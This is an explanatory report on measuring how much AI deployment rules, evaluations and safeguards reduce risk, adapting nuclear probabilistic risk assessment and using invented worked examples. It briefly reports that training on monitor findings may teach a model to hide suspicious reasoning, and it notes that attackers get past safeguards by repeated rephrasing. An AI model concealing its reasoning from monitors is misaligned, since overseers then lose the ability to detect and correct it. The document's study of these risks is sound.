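# Measuring the risk contribution of existing AI deployment rules, evaluations and safeguards

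## What a baseline risk audit would measure

A baseline risk audit estimates how much harm AI systems are likely to cause under the current rules, and how much each rule increases or reduces that harm. An auditor makes both estimates before anyone changes a rule. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to list the ways an accident could unfold and estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. The rules here include policies that AI developers write for themselves, tests they run before releasing a model, filters on what a model will answer, and a growing body of law.

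Most leading developers instead publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The developer tests a new model for, say, hacking skill, and applies a set of protections if the score passes a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation SaferAI, objects that nobody measures risk at any point in this procedure, so nobody can tell how much the protections reduce risk or whether they are enough. A test score also leaves out the attacker, the target and the route of attack, all of which affect the damage.

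### Risk as a quantity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences are. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper that proposes a risk model for regulators, turns this definition into a single figure: the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. For a cyberattack, Murray and colleagues split that figure into four factors, which an analyst multiplies together:

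$$R = N \times a \times p \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of people or groups who attempt this kind of attack, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the damage from one success. $Na$ is the frequency of attempts, so risk is frequency times probability times harm.

In a hypothetical case, 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. The expected loss is $40 million a year. A safeguard that halves the success rate reduces the loss to $20 million. But if AI has meanwhile made attacks so cheap that each group tries twice as often, the loss returns to $40 million, even though the safeguard works as intended.

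An expected value does not distinguish frequent, moderate losses from rare, extreme ones. A loss of $100 million every year and a loss of $10 billion once a century have the same average, but few governments would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues concede that their method handles such extreme events poorly and suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A careful audit would report both that probability and the expected value. Some harms are hard to capture in either figure. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of the field, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point to discrimination and human-rights harms, which are hard to express as clear estimates, and to loss of control over an AI system, for which no relevant historical data exist.

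### Three levels of risk that are easy to confuse

An audit has to distinguish between risk estimates that describe different states of the world. The *current baseline* is the level of risk with today's AI systems and rules in place. The *no-AI baseline* is the level of risk if the people or systems concerned did not use AI. *Pre-mitigation risk*, known as inherent risk in risk management standards, is the estimated risk if a developer deployed an AI system without its safeguards. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

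Suppose the children of a town swim in the river and have four serious accidents a year. The town builds a pool and hires lifeguards, everyone swims there instead, and accidents fall to three a year. Without lifeguards, there would be twelve a year at the pool. (The numbers are again invented.) The four accidents in the river correspond to the no-AI baseline, the twelve to pre-mitigation risk, and the three to the current baseline, which is also the residual risk if the town has only one pool.

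Now suppose a councillor proposes to dismiss the lifeguards. To judge the proposal, she needs to compare the pool without lifeguards to the pool with them, which shows that dismissing them would cause nine more accidents a year. If she instead compares the pool as it is now with the river, she will correctly find that the pool has one fewer accident a year, and may conclude that the town has some margin to spare. But that difference doesn't measure the effect of dismissing the lifeguards. A colleague could make the opposite mistake by taking the twelve accidents a year expected without lifeguards as the current number, and close a pool that is safer than the river.

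Readers of published work on AI risk can easily make the same mistake, because "baseline" there often means the no-AI baseline. Murray and colleagues use the word for a world in which attackers get negligible benefit from AI. They compare it with a world in which attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. In the town's terms, they compare the river with the unguarded pool. This is a sensible way to estimate uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system, but it cannot show how much existing safeguards reduce risk. For some dangers, the no-AI baseline does not exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper that sets out the SaferAI method, makes an exception for loss-of-control scenarios for this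 reason. Those scenarios still have a current baseline, even if it is hard to estimate.

Companies mostly reason about *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what already exists, so their estimates depend on what they count as already existing. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of the same kind of policy, found that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

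Under the second comparison, the baseline rises with each release. If each release adds 3 per cent to the risk that existed the day before, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but after twenty releases the total has risen by about 80 per cent. Analysts should also state increases in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. The same paper leaves open whether a company's baseline should include its own existing systems or only those of its competitors. An audit of rules should fairly clearly include both, because the auditor wants to know how changing one rule affects the total risk from everybody's systems.

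### The contribution of a measure

The *risk contribution* of a measure $m$ is the risk without it minus the risk with it, with everything else left as it now stands:

$$C(m) = R_{\text{without } m} - R_{\text{with } m}$$

The second term includes any risk the measure itself creates. A positive figure means the measure helps. In the town, the lifeguards' contribution is nine fewer accidents per year.

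A safeguard's contribution can also be zero. A filter may stop only clumsy attackers who would have failed anyway, while competent ones get past it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. That result alone does not put the contribution at zero, since the attackers failed the other half of the time and the need for repeated attempts may expose them to detection. But it does show why an auditor can infer so little about a safeguard's value from its existence.

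A negative figure means that the measure increases risk. Some developers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, training the model on what the monitor finds may teach it to hide suspicious reasoning while still producing the unwanted output, which would make the behaviour harder to detect. A safety test can do harm more directly if it gives a model live hacking tools and the model reaches a real target. An auditor who looks only for benefits will record both measures as helpful, or at worst useless.

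An audit that gave each safeguard a single score would also miss that a safeguard can affect some harms more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic defend the option of relaxing their safeguards when a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones, arguing that total risk would barely change. That may be roughly right for a determined criminal who can switch to the other model. Williams and colleagues reply that accidents, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of people exposed to a model, so relaxing the safeguards would raise that part of the risk whatever the competitor does.

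### The measures to audit

The table lists the main measures now in use, with the part of the risk formula that each could change.

| Measure | What it consists of | How it could change risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards | Indirectly, by deciding which other measures apply and when |
| Pre-release evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how easily its safeguards give way | Through the decision to release, delay or protect the model |
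| Technical safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests; classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers; screening of accounts | Fewer people with access; a lower chance that misuse succeeds |
| Human oversight | Staff who review flagged activity; users who confirm an AI agent's plan before it acts | A lower chance that an error turns into harm; less harm when someone steps in early |
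| Reporting duties | Incident reports and published accounts of a model's risks | Fewer repeated failures; a faster response |
| Legal requirements | The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models; state laws in the US | Mostly by obliging developers to adopt the measures above |

These rows overlap, so an auditor who added them up would count some protections twice. If a company promises an evaluation in its framework and the law requires the same evaluation, the public still gets only one evaluation. A framework does not stop attacks by itself, and an evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on a bad result. The overlap matters in practice because companies have adopted frameworks quickly. Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

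### Compliance and capability are different questions

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a rule required, such as running a test, filing a report or keeping a filter switched on. In some industries, the auditor also learns a good deal about how dangerous the product is, because the rule sets a numerical limit on risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, US aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent continued safe flight per billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable.

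*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, argues that no major framework specifies what level of risk is acceptable or how anyone could verify compliance mathematically. The EU's Code of Practice does call for risk estimates, a safety margin that allows for error in them and, under certain conditions, independent outside assessors. But it also accepts a purely verbal estimate such as "moderate", so a developer can comply in full without knowing its risk to within a factor of ten. A company can also fail a compliance audit without endangering anyone, if the rule it broke has no effect on risk.

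A model evaluation establishes what a system can do. Risk estimates often require this information, but it is of little use for predicting how many people will misuse the system or how much damage they will do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 79 per cent score safety as pass or fail, ignoring severity, so a model that lets through a rude joke can get the same score as one that lets through a weapon recipe. Small changes to a test can also alter the scores. *Bounding the Black Box* cites an experiment in which reformatting prompts without changing their meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent.

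Even a perfect capability test would not establish how much risk a model poses. Suppose a developer gives a model to two hundred vetted researchers and later opens it to the public. The model's capabilities and test scores stay the same, but the number of possible attackers increases enormously. *CENTRY* makes the general point that a model's risk can change with the conditions of its deployment.

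### The nearest thing to a published audit

No company or regulator appears to have published a full audit of this kind for AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has come closest. In 2025 it produced a pilot study of the danger that its models might sabotage work, which it called a "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have reached any level of risk fixed in advance. Version 3 of the company's framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, made such reports a regular duty. The policy commits Anthropic to explain how capabilities, threats and active safeguards fit together and to assess the overall level of risk. The first report under the new policy, from February 2026, is an assessment of residual risk in the sense used here, because it evaluates several categories of catastrophic risk in light of both what Anthropic's systems can do and the measures in place.

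The assessment's reliability is disputed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating such work was very low. Even with access to additional unpublished material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because its analysis was not rigorous enough. The next report, from August 2026, had received less outside scrutiny when it was published. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with authority to request an external review had not done so.

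Even a well-supported verdict of "very low" would give only the current level of risk. A regulator would still not know how much risk would rise if the company dropped its classifiers, or whether it would rise at all if the company dropped a reporting duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework includes the risk reduction from safeguards among the factors the company could consider before deploying a model. But Williams and colleagues concluded that companies appear to lack a rigorous method for judging even their own safeguards.

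## How the contribution of one safety measure is calculated

To calculate a measure's risk contribution, an auditor needs to know how much harm would occur without it, which usually nobody has observed. She therefore models how harm occurs, fits the model to present conditions, and removes the measure from the model while keeping everything else the same. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is one way to build such a model.

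### Three questions and a list of scenarios

The usual starting point is a definition by two risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

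Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it does. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion with a probability of 0.01% that costs $100,000 and injures two people. Kaplan advises analysts to begin by writing down the scenario in which everything goes to plan. For an AI service, that means recording who may use the model, which requests it should refuse, and who reads the conversations a filter flags.

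Nobody can list every scenario, as critics of an early study of reactor accidents pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick accept this as a fair criticism of the method. They suggest adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from whatever evidence there is, including the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. For AI, that fact is weak evidence, because developers replace their models so often that most of the record concerns systems no longer in use. Kaplan and Garrick also point out that the criticism applies equally to every option under consideration, so a regulator who distrusts an incomplete analysis of dropping a rule should distrust an incomplete analysis of keeping it just as much.

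### Event trees and fault trees

The analyst next works out how each scenario unfolds. She starts with an *initiating event*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as an event that disturbs the steady state of a plant and could lead to an undesired condition. She then draws an *event tree*, a diagram that branches wherever a safety measure either works or fails.

The NRC illustrates this with a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event. The jumper lands safely if the main parachute opens; otherwise, the outcome depends on the reserve. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps and the reserve fails one of every 100 times it is needed. Both then fail once in 100,000 jumps, so a club whose members make 50,000 jumps a year should expect one death every two years.

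The reserve parachute's failure rate has to be the rate on jumps where the main parachute has already failed. If bad packing ruins both, a reserve that works 99 times out of 100 in ordinary tests may fail much more often on those jumps. Similarly, the probability of any later branch of a tree is conditional on everything that has happened before it.

A *fault tree* explains a single branch by working backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the reserve fails if it tangles, or if the rip cord breaks and the automatic release fails as well. The analyst joins alternative causes with an OR gate and causes that must coincide with an AND gate. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of two independent causes, then:

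$$P(a \text{ AND } b) = ab, \qquad P(a \text{ OR } b) = a + b - ab$$

Tangling alone makes the reserve fail, but a broken rip cord does so only if the release also fails. Engineers use the term *minimal cut set* for a set of faults that causes the failure but would not if any one of them were removed. Tangling is one such set, and the broken rip cord and failed release together are another. Software for large plants works mostly by listing these sets.

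Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that fault trees work well for AI. An analyst of a power grid can combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts like these. Its behaviour can also change when the developer retrains it, and an advanced system may find ways to fail that the fault tree does not include. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

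This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use a model's internals to calculate how often it will misbehave, but it is less serious for an auditor of safeguards. She can test a filter, an account check and a team of reviewers separately, each as a whole, without knowing why the filter misses some cases. Event trees therefore transfer to AI better than fault trees do, at least where the danger comes from people who misuse a model. If the model were trying to get around its safeguards, neither kind of tree would be reliable.

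### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. People make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse an AI service, and its developer has three safeguards. Staff screen accounts before granting access, which misses 50% of attempts. A classifier checks requests and answers, and misses 10% of the attempts that get past screening. A monitoring team looks for suspicious patterns in time to intervene, and misses 40% of the attempts that get past the classifier. Of the attempts that remain, 1% succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage.

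Following the tree, 500 attempts get past screening, 50 of those get past the classifier, and 20 of those get past monitoring. One per cent of 20 is 0.2, so the auditor expects one success every five years:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.01 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$2 \text{ million a year}$$

In a second pathway, some people use other models that have no safeguards and cause a further $8 million of damage a year, which brings the current baseline to $10 million a year. The auditor finds what each safeguard contributes by setting its miss rate to 100% and recalculating the total.

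| Safeguards in force | Attempts that get past them | Protected pathway ($ million) | Total risk ($ million) | Increase over the baseline ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 2 | 10 | – |
| No screening | 40 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| No classifier | 200 | 20 | 28 | 18 |
| No monitoring | 50 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 108 | 98 |

These are long-run averages. If successes on the unprotected pathway also cost $10 million each, the baseline averages one success a year. If successes happen independently of one another, a given year has a 37% chance of none and about an 8% chance of three or more, which would cost at least $30 million. Kaplan and Garrick would have the auditor report this spread as a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

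### Achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely importance

Engineers summarise calculations like these with importance measures, several of which Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined for the NRC. *Risk achievement worth* (RAW) is the factor by which total risk rises if one measure is removed:

$$\text{RAW}(m) = \frac{R_{\text{without } m}}{R_{\text{with } m}}$$

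The classifier's achievement worth is 28/10, or 2.8. Screening has an achievement worth of 1.2, and monitoring has one of 1.3. The NRC also allows analysts to state achievement worth as a difference instead of a ratio, and the last column of the table shows these differences.

The ratio can mislead when the risk from a pathway the safeguard doesn't affect grows or shrinks. If the unprotected models disappeared, the baseline would fall to $2 million and the classifier's worth would rise from 2.8 to 10, although it would still prevent $18 million of damage a year. The difference is usually the better figure for a decision about a rule.

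*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of total risk that comes from sequences in which the measure fails. An attacker on the protected pathway succeeds only when screening, the classifier and monitoring all fail, so all of that $2 million counts toward each safeguard's share. Each safeguard therefore has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 2/10, or 20%.

That looks odd beside achievement worths of 1.2, 2.8 and 1.3, but the two measures answer different questions. Achievement worth concerns the loss from removing a safeguard. Fussell-Vesely importance concerns the gain from perfecting it, and here the gain is the same for all three. A classifier that never missed anything would eliminate the $2 million on the protected pathway and leave the other $8 million untouched. If $q$ is a safeguard's miss rate, the two measures in this example are related by a simple formula:

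$$\text{RAW} = 1 + \text{FV} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

For the classifier, this gives 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. A safeguard that rarely fails can have a small Fussell-Vesely importance but a very large achievement worth. An auditor who ranked measures only by how much of the risk involves their failure would put the most reliable ones near the bottom and might recommend dropping them.

The remaining 80% of the risk lies on a pathway with no safeguards. An audit that scores each existing rule would not reveal this, even though the developer, or more likely a regulator, has the most to gain from addressing that pathway.

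The auditor can use a third measure, *Birnbaum importance*, to decide which inputs to study carefully. In *Importance of Basic Events*, Haugen and Rausand define it as the risk when a component has certainly failed minus the risk when it certainly works. For the classifier, that is $28 million minus $8 million, or $20 million. Each percentage point increase in its miss rate therefore adds $200,000 a year to the risk, compared with $50,000 for monitoring and $40,000 for screening. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, then spending most of the effort on the inputs with the highest Birnbaum importance.

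These figures measure the value of a safeguard, which can differ from the value of the rule that requires it. If a legislature repealed a law requiring classifiers and the developer kept its classifier anyway, the law's contribution would be zero. Nuclear regulators have run into a version of this problem. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a letter from an NRC advisory committee, reports that analysts cannot easily calculate how some requirements affect accident risk, so they rank the equipment by importance and attach requirements to each category. To value a rule directly, an auditor has to add to the model how likely the company is to weaken or drop the safeguard once the rule is gone.

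### Why the contributions do not add up

The three contributions in the table are $2 million, $18 million and $3 million, which add up to $23 million, but removing all three safeguards together adds $98 million. The totals differ because each separate figure assumes that the other two safeguards are still working and stop most of what the missing one would have stopped.

How much risk rises when the developer drops screening depends on the order in which it removes the safeguards. If it drops screening first, risk rises by $2 million, because the classifier and monitoring catch nearly all of the extra attempts. If it drops screening last, after the classifier and monitoring, that step raises risk by $50 million, because screening was the only safeguard left. A government could repeal three rules in three years, each time correctly finding that the rule contributed little, and still end up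 with a large increase in risk.

Adding the figures can also produce too high a total. Used alone, screening would prevent $50 million in losses, the classifier $90 million and monitoring $60 million. A vendor could quote these figures for each product and be accurate every time, but they sum to $200 million, twice the $100 million that the protected pathway would cost with no safeguards.

One way to make the contributions add up is to average each safeguard's effect over all six possible orders of removal, a game theory technique called the Shapley value. This gives $21.5 million for screening, $49.5 million for the classifier and $27 million for monitoring, which total $98 million. The averages might be useful for dividing credit or funding. They are of little use to someone deciding whether to drop screening next month, because dropping it costs $2 million if the other safeguards stay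 and a different amount if they don't. An auditor should calculate the effects of the packages of changes that somebody might make.

### When one cause defeats two safeguards

The example so far assumes that safeguards fail independently, meaning that a request that gets past the classifier is no more likely than any other to get past the monitoring team. Engineers have learned to distrust this assumption. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* describes two valves on parallel lines, with a similar design and the same maker, workload and surroundings. The second valve is a backup for the first, but whatever wears out one is likely to wear out the other, so both fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This is called a *common-cause failure*.

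AI safeguards share many causes of failure. A developer may build its classifier and its monitoring software on the same underlying model, so that both perform poorly in the same obscure language. An attacker who steals an employee's login may be able to switch both off.

Suppose a shared cause defeats the classifier and monitoring together in 5% of attempts, and in the other 95% they fail independently at the old rates. Their joint failure rate was 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. It is now:

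$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.088$$

So 8.8% of the attempts that get past screening also get past both other safeguards. The cost of the protected pathway rises from $2 million to $4.4 million a year, and total risk rises from $10 million to $12.4 million.

The auditor can find the share of attempts that get past both safeguards only by testing both on the same attempts and counting how many both miss. If she tested them separately, she would find that the classifier misses 14.5% of attempts and monitoring misses 43%. Multiplying the two would give 6.2%, which would put the protected pathway at $3.1 million instead of $4.4 million.

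A further layer helps only if the shared cause does not affect it. No matter how many classifiers with the same blind spot the developer adds, the joint failure rate will never fall below 5%. Removing the shared cause, for instance by building monitoring on a different model, would save $2.4 million a year, more than half the protected pathway's current cost.

Bäckström, Krcal and Wang explain in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (2024) that analysts typically treat a common cause as an additional event in the fault tree, joined to the independent failures by an OR gate. They also show that the importance of such an event can be calculated in two ways, which give different results. Attempts in which the shared cause occurs account for $2.5 million of the example's risk, but eliminating the cause saves only $2.4 million, because both safeguards would have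 failed anyway in a few of those attempts. Analysts call both calculations "Fussell-Vesely". Bäckström and colleagues prefer the one that gives the saving, because its meaning is clear to anyone deciding what to fix. The difference is small in this example, but it grows as failure probabilities rise, and AI safeguards miss things far more often than reactor pumps fail to start.

### Harm that the measure does itself

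A safeguard can also cause harm. In the example without the shared cause, suppose that monitoring requires the developer to store users' private conversations, and that thieves steal them twice a year, doing $500,000 of damage each time. The thefts raise the current baseline from $10 million to $11 million. Without monitoring, total risk is still $13 million because there are no stored conversations to steal. Monitoring's contribution therefore falls from $3 million to $2 million.

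The standard definition of achievement worth could hide the harm a safety measure does. It measures how much risk would rise if a component had failed or was unavailable, but those conditions differ for a harmful measure. If monitoring stopped catching anybody but kept storing conversations, total risk would be $14 million. If the developer abolished monitoring, total risk would be $13 million. An auditor of a rule change needs the figure for abolition.

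If there were seven thefts a year, monitoring would cause $3.5 million of harm and prevent $3 million, so it would increase total risk even though it worked as intended. A later section examines the incident record to see how often AI safety measures cause incidents in practice.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Nobody knows a miss rate or a success rate exactly, and multiplying best guesses hides the auditor's uncertainty. Kaplan distinguishes how often an event happens, which is a fact about the world, from the analyst's uncertainty about that frequency. He recommends expressing the uncertainty as a probability curve over the possible frequencies. The curve is wide when evidence is scarce and narrows as more comes in.

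The analyst gives each input a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses experts' estimates of the most likely value and a confidence interval. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that cover orders of magnitude because, they argue, there are too few data on new or very rare events to justify anything finer. The analyst then combines the ranges by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the total risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, from which the analyst can read off an average, a median, or the chance that losses exceed some limit.

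Suppose the auditor is 90% confident that the classifier's miss rate, the 1% success rate and the $10 million of damage each lie between a third of her best estimate and three times it. She gives each a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve common in this work. The simulated cost of the protected pathway then has a median of $2 million and a 90% range from $0.3 million to $13.4 million. Its average, the expected loss, is $3.9 million. An audit that reported only the $2 million she got by multiplying her best estimates would understate the expected loss by almost half, because errors on the high side add more to the average than errors on the low side take away.

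The simulation also assumes that the three errors are unrelated. If all three estimates came from the same optimistic expert, they may all be too low. In the extreme case, the range would run from about $0.07 million to $54 million.

The analyst gets a range for a measure's contribution by calculating risk with and without the measure in every draw, using the same random values for both, and subtracting. In the example, the classifier's contribution has a 90% range of roughly $4 million to $85 million. This range is wide but excludes zero, so the auditor can be confident that the classifier helps, but not how much. The benefit of monitoring is less certain. If monitoring causes $1 million of harm a year through stolen conversations, it does more harm than good in about one draw in six.

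### Measuring a safeguard without removing it

Serious incidents are so rare that an auditor can't learn much from past ones to improve her inputs. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that screening works as the example assumes and that it does nothing. If it does nothing, there should be 1.2 successes a year instead of 1. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a year without an incident would raise her confidence that screening works from 50% to only 55%. If she were similarly unsure about the classifier, which makes a much larger difference, the same year would raise her confidence in it to 86%. She could learn faster by switching a safeguard off and counting what got through, but that would expose the public to the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. There are several ways to get part of the answer without switching anything off.

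In a **seeded test**, testers send realistic harmful requests through the live service without telling the staff who run the safeguards. If the classifier misses 10 out of 100 planted requests, its true miss rate for requests of that kind probably lies between 5% and 18%. To find common-cause failures, the testers must let every safeguard examine every planted request, including those that an earlier safeguard would have blocked. In the example, the classifier and monitoring should both miss about 40 of 1,000 such requests if they fail independently, and about 88 if they share the blind spot.

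Seeded tests also help estimate how many real attempts there are. If the safeguards detect 980 real attempts in a year and 98% of planted ones, the true number is about 1,000. But this works only if the planted requests resemble the real ones. Testers tend to write the kinds of requests they already know about, and the attempts that matter most may be of a kind no tester has thought of.

Better tests of the classifier would also do little to make the estimate of its contribution more precise. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 18% lowers the contribution only from $19 million to $16.4 million, because the $20 million that the protected pathway would cost without the classifier does not depend on the miss rate. Uncertainty about the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do matters much more, and testing the classifier cannot resolve it.

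To replay past cases, the developer runs stored conversations from known misuse attempts through a different set of safeguards offline. This is inexpensive, exposes nobody to danger, and lets the auditor test directly whether monitoring would have caught what the classifier stopped. The main weakness is that stored cases are usually ones that somebody noticed. If the old safeguards never detected a certain kind of attack, it won't appear among the known cases, and the replay will make the safeguards look better than they are. A stored conversation also ends where the old safeguard stopped it, so the record doesn't show whether the user would have given up or tried again with different wording.

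An auditor can run a safeguard without enforcing it, which software engineers call shadow mode. The safeguard examines real requests and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This is a good way to find out how often a proposed safeguard would interrupt legitimate users, and it removes no existing protection. Putting a safeguard that is already in force into shadow mode amounts to removing it. In the example, doing this to the classifier would add about $50,000 a day to expected losses. A safer version keeps the classifier's blocks in force and also sends the blocked requests to the monitoring team, to see which ones the team would have flagged by itself. Either way, users never meet the refusal under study, so the auditor learns nothing about how they would respond to it.

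**Staggered changes.** The developer introduces, tightens or relaxes a safeguard at different times in different regions or for different groups of customers, and compares the results. Unlike the other methods, this can detect changes in people's behaviour, because some are under the new rule and others under the old one. If the developer removed the classifier for a random 5% of users for one month, expected damage would rise by only $75,000, which might be acceptable. But fewer than one additional attempt would get past all the safeguards in that month, which is too few to measure the effect. A trial large enough to give a clear answer would do real harm. Staggering a stricter rule avoids that problem, but the effect of tightening a rule may differ in size from the effect of loosening it. Attackers may also open new accounts to move from the protected group to the unprotected one, which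 exaggerates the difference between the groups, and a new model released halfway through can invalidate the comparison.

These methods mostly miss *deterrence*. Suppose another 500 people a year would attempt misuse if they didn't know about the classifier. Logs don't record them, and planted requests don't represent them. Without the classifier there would be 1,500 attempts a year, total risk would be $38 million instead of $28 million, and the classifier's contribution would be $28 million instead of $18 million. A staggered change would detect deterrence only if would-be attackers knew which group they were in.

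*Displacement* has the opposite effect, lowering the classifier's contribution. The classifier stops 180 attempts a year that would otherwise get past all the safeguards. Suppose a third of them move to an unprotected model, where they succeed at the same 1% rate and account for $6 million of the $8 million lost there. Those attackers would have stayed if the classifier had not blocked them, so removing it would reduce losses on the unprotected pathway to $2 million. Total risk without the classifier would then be $22 million, and its contribution would be $12 million. Depending on deterrence and displacement, the estimated contribution can therefore range from $12 million to $28 million with the same classifier test results.

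Attackers also learn how to get past safeguards, whereas a pump with a 10% chance of failing does not become more likely to fail because somebody has studied it. The NRC's definition of human error explicitly excludes malevolent behaviour. The US Department of Homeland Security, in a definition that the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon reprints, describes an adaptive adversary as one who may counter a security measure or exploit a weakness that the measure created. If each try independently has a 10% chance of beating the classifier, an attacker who can keep rephrasing a request has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten tries. Once he finds wording that works reliably and posts it online, the miss rate for everyone who copies him approaches 100%. Total risk then climbs towards $28 million a year, the level without the classifier, even though the classifier is still running and may still pass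 last year's tests. An auditor should therefore date every miss rate she uses, and measure it again when a new way round the safeguard becomes public.

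## What nuclear regulators learned by auditing existing rules

American nuclear regulators wrote many of their rules before they could measure risk, and have spent the fifty years since estimating what those rules achieve. According to the NRC's history of this effort, regulators based the early rules on experience, test results and expert judgment, without numerical estimates of risk. Much AI regulation today has a similar basis, so the nuclear record is a useful guide to what a baseline risk audit can find and what it tends to miss.

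### Rules built around the largest pipe

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the regulator until 1975, required reactor designers to show that a plant would survive a set of "credible" accidents, called design-basis accidents. The most prominent was the sudden rupture of one of the largest pipes carrying cooling water to the reactor. The reasoning was that if the emergency pumps could cope with that, they could cope with anything smaller.

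The AEC had tried and failed to estimate the probability of accidents. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history published by the NRC, recounts that some experts consulted for the AEC's 1957 accident study refused to give a probability because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could know it. In the mid-1960s a contractor did provide estimates, which ranged from one catastrophic accident in 100 million years to one in 10 million billion years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. The AEC traced much of the error to common-cause failures, which the contractor had no good way to estimate.

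### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a new study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took three years and cost about $4 million. The result, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is better known by its report number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team built event trees and fault trees to find ways the core could melt at two plants, one with a pressurised water reactor and one with a boiling water reactor. A core can melt even after the reactor shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat and has to be cooled.

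The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Their median estimates for the pressurised reactor show where that risk came from.

| Initiating event | How often it happens | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break (over 6 inches) | Once in 10,000 years | 3 |
| Medium break (2 to 6 inches) | Three times in 10,000 years | 6 |
| Small break (½ inch to 2 inches) | Once in 1,000 years | 20 |
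| Loss of power from the grid | Once in 5 years | 6 |
| Failure of two valves between high- and low-pressure pipes | Four times in a million years | 4 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | Once in 10 million years | 0.1 |

Large breaks, the accident at the centre of the rules, contributed much less to risk than small breaks did. Small breaks happen ten times as often, and the emergency pumps that deal with them were not significantly more reliable than those for large breaks.

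The figure for power failures comes from a short event tree. The plant loses outside power about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators then fails with a probability of 0.00015, and the operators fail to get outside power back within about an hour with a probability of 0.2:

$$0.2 \times 0.00015 \times 0.2 = 0.000006$$

The middle figure assumes the plant has lost outside power. With outside power available, the same backup system would fail with a probability of 0.00004. It was more likely to fail in a power cut largely because some of its pumps depended on emergency generators, and the plant's two reactors shared one of those generators.

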